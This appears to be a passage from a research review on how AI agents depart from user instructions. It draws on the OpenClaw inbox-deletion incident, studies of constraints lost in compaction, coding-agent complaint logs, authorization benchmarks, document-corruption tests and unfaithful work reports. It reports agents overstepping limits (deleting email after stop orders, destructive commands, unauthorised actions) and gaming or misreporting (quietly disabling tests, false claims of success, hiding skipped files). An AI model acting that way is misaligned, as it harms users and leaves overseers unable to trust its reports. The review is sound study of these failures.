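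It's also unclear which part of StateForge helps. In a rerun it scored 0.428, while a plain recap with a matching budget of model calls and text scored 0.441, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment gives no evidence that removing dependent conclusions works better than a good recap, though the idea is sensible. The tracker can be fairly small. One with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did about as well as one with 122 billion, though one with 2 billion did far worse.

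### Conditions lost in compression

A requirement can also disappear without the user changing anything. A long task can fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Before that happens, the software usually has the model summarise the work so far, deletes the original conversation and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. A larger window would postpone it, but according to *Slipstream* (2026), models become less accurate as the context grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information. Some systems compact at fixed intervals instead. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that this often happens in the middle of a subtask and erases information the model still needs.

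In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted some of the email of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, apparently because of compaction. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that she had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox before using it on her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she ordered it to stop twice, in different words, before running to the computer that hosted it and ending the processes by hand.

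Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". That is plausible, because the instruction was in the chat, not in the agent's memory file, which survives compaction. But she also said she had tried to delete every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files and might have missed one. A lost instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent carried on after two new orders to stop. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it "attempted to delete" them.

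Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested the explanation with a different inbox of 460 emails. They told an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. They ran the job 20 times up to compaction, then continued each run in five separate ways, each with a different message, such as "Keep going", that did not allow the agent to delete anything. No agent deleted an email before compaction, but agents did so in 30 of the 100 continuations afterwards.

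Agents deleted email in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary omitted the user's rule, and in two of the 25 where the summary preserved it. Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction cut the number of continuations with deletions from 30 to 13. This is good evidence that the rule's absence was a large part of the cause, but agents sometimes broke the rule even after it was repeated. These rates are rough because the 100 continuations share only 20 summaries.

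In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints such as "use metric, not imperial" into long histories and found that, on average, only 17% survived compaction. Users can improve the odds a little by marking a constraint as important or repeating it, and constraints near the end of the history usually survived more often than those at the start. The conditions were harsh, though, because most of the summaries came from fairly small open models, which on average shortened a history to less than a hundredth of its length.

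*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger models on jobs lasting hours. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that has been dropped can't be recovered.

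Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73, although the summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues found no sign that the missing rules led agents to cheat, and the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction.

Benchmark scores can hide this kind of loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether compaction happened often or rarely. Salle and colleagues argue that an agent can recover most of what a summary omits, including its progress, by rereading its own files. The files don't contain a rule about what to avoid, so the agent can't recover the rule that way.

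The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, from which Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary omitted 19% of them, or 24.5% by a second AI judge's count. It omitted only 6.2% of requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. In the customer-list job, a summary would probably keep "one row per household" but would be more likely to drop "don't change the phone numbers". Salle and colleagues did not measure how often an omission spoiled the result.

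Wang and colleagues propose storing constraints outside the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting constraint to a separate list, which the software attaches after every compaction. This method preserved more than 90% of the inserted constraints. On two-choice questions about what the agent should do next, the share of answers that respected the constraint rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

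But the small model only adds new constraints to the list, skipping duplicates, and has no step for removing one the user withdraws. If the shop owner first said "don't contact businesses" and later lifted the ban, the list would still contain it after every compaction. StateForge does remove withdrawn requirements, but it wasn't tested on constraints disappearing from a summary. Long jobs where users may change their minds need protection against both lost and outdated constraints, which is one reason to store interpretations in dated versions.

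### Handing work to another agent

A main agent can delay compaction by giving parts of the job to subagents, each with its own context window. It then has to write instructions for each subagent, and these can omit a condition just as a summary can. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Salle and colleagues leave a comparison between subagents and compaction to future work.

The closest evidence comes from *RECAP* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studied a system where one agent talks to the user and a second, the planner, turns the conversation into steps for other agents. In one example, a user asks for an Italian restaurant, the first agent offers pasta or pizza, and the user decides on Mexican food instead. A planner that received the whole dialogue included searches for pizza and pasta in its plan. It had treated the agent's suggestions as requests and failed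 to drop the original goal.

Mitra and colleagues gave the planner either the full dialogue, a generic summary, or a rewrite that stated the user's latest intent explicitly. Human judges compared the resulting plans in pairs. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each version won. Most of the rest were ties.

| What the planner received | User changed the goal | Underspecified request | All dialogues |
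|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 21.4 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Generic summary | 2.4 | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Explicit intent | 50.0 | 17.5 | 31.9 |

When the user had changed the goal, the generic summary did worse than the untouched dialogue and lost half of its comparisons. This fits the IntentFlux result that shortening a conversation doesn't determine which parts still apply. But the evidence is limited because the dialogues were synthetic, the judges assessed plans that no agent had carried out, and the planner used GPT-4o, a much older model than those in the other tests.

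The explicit rewrite had no advantage on underspecified requests. Mitra and colleagues had told the rewriting model to make reasonable assumptions when the user left something open, and they suspect that it sometimes made unnecessary ones. A planner that sees only the rewrite can't easily tell these assumptions from what the user asked for, so it can treat the rewriting model's guess as a firm instruction.

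## When the agent has the instruction and does something else

An agent can have a correct, up-to-date interpretation and still produce a different result. Suppose the shop owner has asked for one row per household and added "don't change the phone numbers". At least four things can still go wrong:

- **Breaking a stated constraint:** the agent reformats the phone numbers anyway.
- **Adding unrequested work:** the agent emails customers to confirm their addresses, which the owner neither asked for nor ruled out.
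- **Faulty execution:** the agent means to merge every household but misses some because its comparison is case-sensitive.
- **Gradual damage:** the agent edits the list many times over several months, and some of the edits corrupt a few postcodes.

Whether an agent has added work or only done its job carelessly depends on what the user permitted. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, distinguishes the two by whether the user authorised that class of action. An agent that books a hotel when asked only to compare three has done something the user never authorised. If the user asks it to book the best hotel within a budget and it doesn't confirm the final price, it had permission to book but skipped a step.

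### What developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public software projects. Most of the sessions came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and the rest from the SWE-chat collection. Some agents worked inside a code editor and others from the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger jobs.

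Tang and colleagues counted a mismatch only if the developer visibly objected to it, for example by correcting the agent or repeating an instruction. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection may make sense only in light of an instruction several messages earlier. It had to quote the conversation as evidence for each mismatch.

This first pass produced 29,896 candidate episodes, many of them wrong. Sometimes the model had flagged behaviour that the developer had not complained about. In other cases, it had flagged a failure by the agent that the log couldn't confirm, such as not editing a file, when the edit may have been made outside the chat. A second pass to remove such errors left 16,118 episodes, or 53.9%. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. On a sample of 30 sessions, they gave the method 1.77 out of 2 for finding all the episodes.

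GPT-5.4 then labelled the form of each episode. The table gives the percentage of episodes with each label. The columns add up to more than 100 because 30% of episodes received more than one label.

| What went wrong | All | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 38.33 | 32.26 | 49.49 |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95 | 28.39 | 24.31 |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58 | 20.36 | 26.66 |
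| Wrote faulty code | 17.82 | 22.89 | 8.49 |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56 | 12.78 | 9.30 |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20 | 11.50 | 7.80 |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87 | 2.09 | 4.32 |

The broken constraints ranged from minor to serious. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, and one expanded a small database change into a full migration. Others ran destructive commands without permission.

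Agents often went beyond the request by treating a question as an instruction. One developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent assumed this was a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. The agent both misread the question and overstepped, and 39% of overreach episodes carried both labels.

None of the seven forms corresponds to gradual damage, perhaps because developers don't complain about damage they haven't noticed or haven't connected with the edit that caused it.

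Constraint violations made up nearly half of the command-line episodes, but episodes of any kind were less frequent there, at 0.051 per user message compared with 0.132 in code editors. The two settings also involved different agents and tasks, so the way of working may not have caused the difference.

### Causes, costs and changes over time

The most common cause, at 36.49%, was "instruction-following failure", in which the agent did not follow a clear instruction and nothing in the log explained why. GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause in another 26.85% of episodes. Underspecified instructions accounted for 15.36%, acting before learning enough about the project for 11.11%, and deliberately widening the scope for 9.47%. Only 4.30% involved losing earlier context. These figures are less reliable than those for form, because in a 100-episode test sample GPT-5.4 matched the experts' agreed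 label for cause 72% of the time, compared with 84% for form.

Most episodes (90.50%) only made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust in the agent. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those, the agent's change to a login service's configuration destroyed existing user data. Developers may have prevented worse outcomes by stepping in early, so the low rate of damage doesn't show that the agents would be safe without supervision.

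Only 9.33% of episodes had a resolution visible in the conversation. The outcomes of the other 90.67% are unknown, and some may have been resolved, since developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a repair. Of the visible resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer pushed back, 5.52% came from the developer taking over, and 2.99% came from the agent correcting itself. This imbalance is partly due to the method, which included an episode only if the developer objected. An agent that caught its own mistake before anyone complained would usually not appear in the data.

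Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. The shares of episodes involving constraint violations and inaccurate reports grew, while those involving faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach shrank. Because episodes became less frequent overall, the larger share of constraint violations doesn't mean that agents broke more constraints than before. The evidence for that larger share is stronger than for inaccurate reports, because the increase was statistically significant for code editors and the command line separately. The increase in the share of inaccurate reports was significant only in the combined data, so the growing share of command-line sessions may explain part of it.

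Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than it rewards following a developer's particular wishes, because tests can more easily measure whether code works. That would fit the trend, but they can't check it with their data.

The main limitation is that the data leave out mismatches nobody complained about, such as when a developer quietly fixes a small bug, discards the agent's work without comment, or never notices the problem. The percentages are therefore shares of visible complaints, and they probably understate failures that developers can easily fix by hand.

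### Pushback and the code that survives

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a second view of similar work and doesn't depend entirely on complaints. It collects sessions that developers chose to log publicly, and by September 2026 it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts. Tang and colleagues used an earlier version of the collection, so the two studies are not fully independent.

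In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

The 50.2% pushback figure in SWE-chat is about ten times the rate of episodes that Tang and colleagues found in command-line sessions, largely because the studies count different things. SWE-chat counts a user's change of direction partway through a task as pushback, even if the agent did nothing wrong. It also counts each objection to the same mistake separately. The model that classified the prompts agreed with human experts only 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback. The figure is better evidence of how much users steer agents than of how often agents fail. An AI judge gave 87.5% of all sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100.

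Baumann and colleagues also replayed each agent's edits in order and compared the results with the version that the developer committed (saved to the project's history). Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit. Developers deleted about 30%, and agents or developers overwrote most of the rest. The survival rate was 44.3% in the April 2026 release. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of projects also more than tripled and the mix of agents changed.

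Survival is only a rough measure of whether code matched what the developer wanted. Developers may discard good code after changing their minds, or keep bad code they haven't read carefully. When agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a higher share of their lines survived (65.0%). But those commits introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when humans wrote all the code. The survival figure also leaves out sessions whose output the developer abandoned completely, because those logs never reach the collection.

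### Acting beyond the user's authority

Researchers can catch mismatches that no user complained about if they define in advance what the agent may not do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, did this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They built their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, by expanding 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and healthcare.

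Each task has an "authorization contract", A = (I, C, O), where I is the user's instruction, C is a set of completion criteria, and O is a set of actions the user has not authorised. A run is complete if it meets at least one criterion in C, and out of authorisation if the agent takes any action in O. An AI judge assesses these separately, so a run can be both. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix, but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

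Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, across 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. It was almost the same as the overall rate, at 19.1%, among runs that completed the task, so completion did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority.

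More reasoning made almost no difference to the average rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But from low to high effort, the rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under an ordinary pressure, such as a tempting item next to the one they were working on (23.5% of runs), than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). In another 91 pairs, the rate was 17.9% when overstepping would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. A test for harm alone would have missed more than a third of the oversteps.

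Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. This doesn't prove that asking prevented the oversteps, because the agents chose when to ask. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, the agent didn't contact the user until after its first unauthorised action.

Every task is based on a case where an agent had overstepped, and the software deliberately leaves the forbidden action available, so the 19.2% is not an everyday rate. It is also not a rate of disobedience, because the designers kept any text that would reveal the forbidden action out of the agent's view, and the agent usually had to infer the limit from the request. Some tasks use a vague or ambiguous instruction, and an agent that chooses the wrong reading has misunderstood the limits of its authority rather than ignored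 them.

Reviewers can also disagree about what the agent was authorised to do. In one task, a performer asks the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of past shows, and the AI agent adds the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer considered this unauthorised, but the AI judge classified the details as harmless context. The two agreed on 97 of 100 runs, so such disagreements probably had little effect on the overall rate.

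### Damage that builds up over many edits

An agent can follow every instruction and still damage the material it is working on. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this with DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft benchmark of 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography.

The test uses pairs of edits that should cancel out. A model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. Software compares the original document with the version after a series of edits and scores their similarity, where 100% means nothing of substance has changed. Each field has its own scoring rules. For a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't.

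Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on ten such round trips, or 20 edits. The table shows the average score, in percent, for four of the models and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
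| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

The three strongest models lost an average of 25%. About 80% or more of the damage came from large drops in a few round trips, not from steady decline. Many of the other round trips were almost perfect, so a user who checked a few edits and found no problems could easily miss the one that caused most of the damage.

The stronger models mostly corrupted content, while the weaker ones mostly deleted it. Corruption can be harder to spot. In the customer list, a missing household would change the row count, but a wrong postcode would leave it at 885.

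Scores were lower for larger documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Scores also varied by field. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98% after 20 edits, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields.

In the main test, models had no tools and had to write out the changed files. Laban and colleagues then gave four GPT models a simple harness that could read and write files and run code. All four did worse, by 6 points on average. GPT-5.4 lost about 3 points, and a better harness might have reversed the result.

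Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* responded to discussion of the research. The researchers described the benchmark as a stress test in which people do little checking between steps, and said that the harness did not represent products built for particular kinds of work. Such products can reduce the damage by checking the output as they go. The researchers also stressed that they had measured whether content survived, not whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user.

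The round trips can miss errors too. If a model files a train ticket under "food" when it splits the ledger, then merges the files correctly, the final ledger matches the original and the test misses the mistake. The tested models are also no longer the newest, and scores had been rising quickly over the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. But the problem also appears in *DocOps* (2026), which tests agents on documents in their original file formats. It found that performance fell substantially as tasks required agents to track more steps and preserve a document's structure.

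### Misunderstanding or non-compliance

When an agent doesn't follow an instruction, it may have misunderstood it, or understood it and not complied. Clearer wording can prevent a misunderstanding, but an agent that understands an instruction and breaks it may need an outside restriction, such as software that locks a column of phone numbers so the agent can't edit it.

It's often impossible to tell from a log why an agent broke an instruction it had received. For example, a log might contain the message "don't change the phone numbers", followed by an edit that reformats 300 of them. The rule may have been left out of a summary before the edit. The agent may also have thought that "change" meant altering the digits, not the spacing. Or it may have understood the rule and gone ahead anyway.

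Tang and colleagues' largest category of cause, instruction-following failure, doesn't show whether the agent understood the instruction. It is a residual category for cases where the instruction was clear and the log showed no other explanation. GPT-5.4 found direct evidence for 94% of the causes it assigned to this category, but a clear instruction followed by a violation is evidence only of the failure. The labels can also be uncertain. GPT-5.4 classed the case of the deleted login data as a violation of a stated constraint, although it described the constraint as one that "should have been inferred" once the data loss became visible.

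Asking the agent to restate the instruction gives some evidence of whether it forgot. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) had models develop ideas from a brief over many turns, then asked them to repeat the brief. They did so with 97.3% accuracy, yet some had broken its constraints. This "knows-but-violates" pattern makes forgetting an unlikely explanation. But a model that can repeat a constraint when asked may not have taken it into account while working.

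The evidence is stronger when the agent mentions the constraint unprompted. In one test in *SEAM* (2026), agents made bookings after the user had stated a budget. They exceeded it in 61.0% of one set of runs and 38.5% of another. In more than 60% of those violations, the agent named the limit in its final message and reported the booking anyway. These agents had clearly registered the number, but they may have misunderstood how binding it was, treating it as a preference instead of a firm limit.

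The reasoning an agent writes before it acts can rule out more explanations. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes agents in real coding sessions that reasoned they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them, so a misunderstanding is unlikely.

An explanation the agent gives afterwards is much weaker evidence. After OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email, she asked whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". Yue believed the instruction had been lost in compaction. The agent could have produced the same reply from her question alone, since the question repeated the instruction.

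An experiment can distinguish between explanations for an agent's behavior that a single log can't. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested an agent that was told to prepare a plan for returning a live system to an earlier version, but not to carry it out. The task, tools, pressure to finish and first two steps were the same in each run. The agent broke the rule only when it had dropped out of the agent's context. One pair of runs could differ by chance, so a reliable answer requires many repetitions.

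Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment included those repetitions. The rule was missing from the summary in all but two cases, but an investigator who saw only the user's instruction and the unauthorised deletions could have classed every case as non-compliance.

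## Reports that do not match the work

Users often rely on the agent's closing report because the alternative is to read a log of perhaps hundreds of tool calls or inspect the result directly. Other agents may depend on the report too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent resuming a job in a fresh context relies on records of what earlier sessions did, so a false claim can carry over into later work.

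A report can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not the work succeeded. In the customer-list example, an agent might correctly remove all 115 surplus rows but report that it removed 105, and the mailing would still go well. Another agent might remove only 40 rows and report that it had matched exact email addresses and had not looked for households. The job would be unfinished, but the owner would know not to print the letters yet.

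### Claims that agents later took back

Yang and colleagues call a report unfaithful if it makes false or unsupported claims about the agent's actions and results. They started from 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, a label given to 22.58% of the episodes in the earlier study. They kept only the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims from 297 cases.

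An admission is weak evidence by itself, because an agent may agree with a user who is mistaken. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each claim with the log and set aside 56 that they could not settle from it. They sorted the other 339 into four categories and eleven subtypes. The table gives the percentage of claims in each, and some claims belong to more than one.

| Category | What the agent got wrong | Share | Example |
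|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | A quantity | 3.2 | Reported 14 pending to-do files when there were 10 |
| | An action | 3.8 | Listed a chart button among seven places that had received a tooltip, though the button had none |
| | The outcome of a check | 6.2 | Reported "All clean" from filtered output that showed only that the check had run |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | The source | 0.9 | Traced a piece of page code to the wrong component |
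| | The object | 3.8 | Edited a settings list, then reported the change on a different part of the page |
| | The version | 3.5 | Placed a fix in a change that the project had merged an hour before the fix existed |
| Overstated success (69.3%) | Completeness | 32.4 | Reported all changes in place when some controls still used the old text boxes |
| | Conditions covered | 20.9 | Raised a search limit to 20,000 results, but the page went on requesting 100 |
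| | What a partial result proves | 16.5 | Tested a plugin against a stand-in, then told the user it should start normally; it hung |
| Faulty explanations (12.4%) | A cause | 7.4 | Blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it |
| | A technical rule | 5.0 | Stated that a program prints no completion message in trial runs, though it does |

One of the overstated successes involved a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins a project. The agent merged the code, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded a branch and reported "Done". But it had uploaded its work to a new branch in the main project, while the pull request drew on a branch in the contributor's own copy. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent first tried a different branch name, which changed nothing, then found the mistake and uploaded the work to the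 contributor's copy. This time it checked that the pull request contained the new code.

The agent had done real work before it wrote "Done". If the user had asked for proof, the agent could have pointed to 225 passing tests, but those were only evidence that the code worked, not that it had been delivered. Checking the pull request would have revealed the problem.

The 69.3% figure covers only errors that users noticed and agents conceded, so it may not hold for unfaithful claims in general. People tend to notice unfinished work when they try to use it, but a wrong explanation of why a bug occurred may never cause trouble once the bug is gone.

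Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were only 3 turns and 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude gaps when the user was reading or thinking, but include some work to finish the job that would have been needed even after an honest report. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions, though they were probably annoyed by the failing software as well as the false claims.

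### The share of reports affected

Yang and colleagues drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat to estimate how common unfaithful claims are, and took one report from each session where they could. Of the 435 reports suitable for the study, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

The 37% includes minor errors and claims that went further than the evidence without being shown to be false, so it isn't the share of jobs that failed. It could also be too low, since a report stayed in the total even if the annotators couldn't settle some of its claims. Company projects may differ from the public ones in SWE-chat.

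The same team built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. Its input is a report and the log of the work that preceded it, without the user's later complaints. It picks out the claims that can be checked against the log and compares each one with the record, using the four categories as a guide. For a claim that a test passed, for example, it has to establish what the test covered and which version of the code it ran on. It then labels the claim faithful or unfaithful and quotes its evidence.

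For the baseline, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same log and asked it only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They compared the two methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

| Measure, in percent | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught (recall) | 86.98 | 59.71 |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93 | 78.75 |
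| Macro-F1 | 93.06 | 80.42 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones. FaithDetector scored 88.91 on unfaithful claims and 97.21 on faithful ones. The baseline missed about 40% of the unfaithful claims, while FaithDetector missed 13%. Macro-F1 understates this difference because both methods do well on faithful claims.

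In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the saved code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this and the baseline did not. FaithDetector also wrongly flagged a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The annotators had accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file.

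The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the categories, because FaithDetector also had more detailed instructions than the baseline. The detector also depends on the log, so if an agent never checked whether a web page works, the detector can label "the page works" as unsupported but can't determine whether it is true.

### False success

Benchmarks with a known correct outcome can expose false reports that no user has challenged. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, an agent's claim that a task is complete when the system's state shows it is not. The data included 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-bench by eight model families. Agents failed 1,730 of these runs, and Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". The table gives the percentage of failures of each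 kind.

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45 | 38 | 17 |
| Retail | 895 | 47 | 28 | 24 |
| Telecom | 442 | 3 | 79 | 18 |

False successes made up 36% of all failures, or about 6% of all runs. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

The phrase search could mislabel an agent's work as a false success if the agent truthfully reported a refund but got another part of the task wrong. Human checkers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

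In the telecom tasks, both the simulated user and the agent can check the state of the system, which may discourage the agent from making a false claim or expose one before the conversation ends. But telecom was the only domain where the user could do this, and it differs from the others in other ways, so Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, so the labels don't depend on wording. It recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. The models were much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the sample leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. The result supports the claim that false success occurs even without a chatty closing message, but it is less reliable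 as an estimate of how often current agents report it.

Advani also tested whether AI judges could spot false successes on τ²-bench by reading the log. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. None of the five judge models scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat confident language as a sign of completion. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. FaithDetector's much better results can't be compared directly with these, because FaithDetector uses a newer model and checks individual claims, while Advani's judges had to decide whether the whole task had succeeded.

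### Business records that contradict the agent

ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment, checks the records an agent leaves behind. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty, as the traveller would find out at check-in.

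For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 tasks for AI agents in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consultancy. Each attempt at a task starts from the same records, and a simulated user supplies further details when the agent asks. Software then compares the final database with the required one, so an agent can take any route to the right outcome. On 30 tasks, an AI judge also checks the agent's final message for required statements, such as a warning that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room.

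Every model attempted each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts but passed all 20 attempts on only 241 of the 507 tasks. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4% of attempts but passed all 20 on only 128 tasks. A user who finds one report correct therefore has limited grounds for trusting the next one, even on the same task.

Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* examines 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67.24% of them, the agent had used a tool that changes records, received no explicit error from its last tool call, and ended with a message indicating that the task was complete. Someone reading only the log could easily have mistaken these attempts for successes. Agents left a wrong value in the database in 77.61% of the failures, made a change nobody had asked for in 43.30%, and missed a required change in 25.36%. These percentages overlap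 because some databases contained several errors.

The 67.24% is not a rate of false reports, because an agent can fail a task and still report its actions accurately. In one task, a traveller wanted to move from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allowed only with a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. Because that report was true, checking it against the agent's actions would not have revealed the failure. Checking the actions against the policy would have.

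### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied overclaiming, in which an agent reports work that its own log shows it did not do. In each of the five jobs in their benchmark, OverclaimBench, the agent reviews a set of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service, and is asked to report how it scoped its review. The files fit into every tested model's context window.

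A file counted as touched if even one line unique to it reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. An AI judge then compared the agent's account of its review with the list of files the agent had touched. The table shows the results for six of the 12 models, as percentages of all runs.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
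|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| All 12 models | 32.1 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 35.9 |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it claims a full review or doesn't say that the review was incomplete. By that definition, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Counting omissions matters because Grok 4.6 made the fewest false claims of the six models, but in more than half of its runs the user would not have learned that it had skipped files.

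The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring subagents led agents to cover more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, were still misleading.

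These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and used large sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Agents given a few short files would probably do better.

### What laboratories report about their own models

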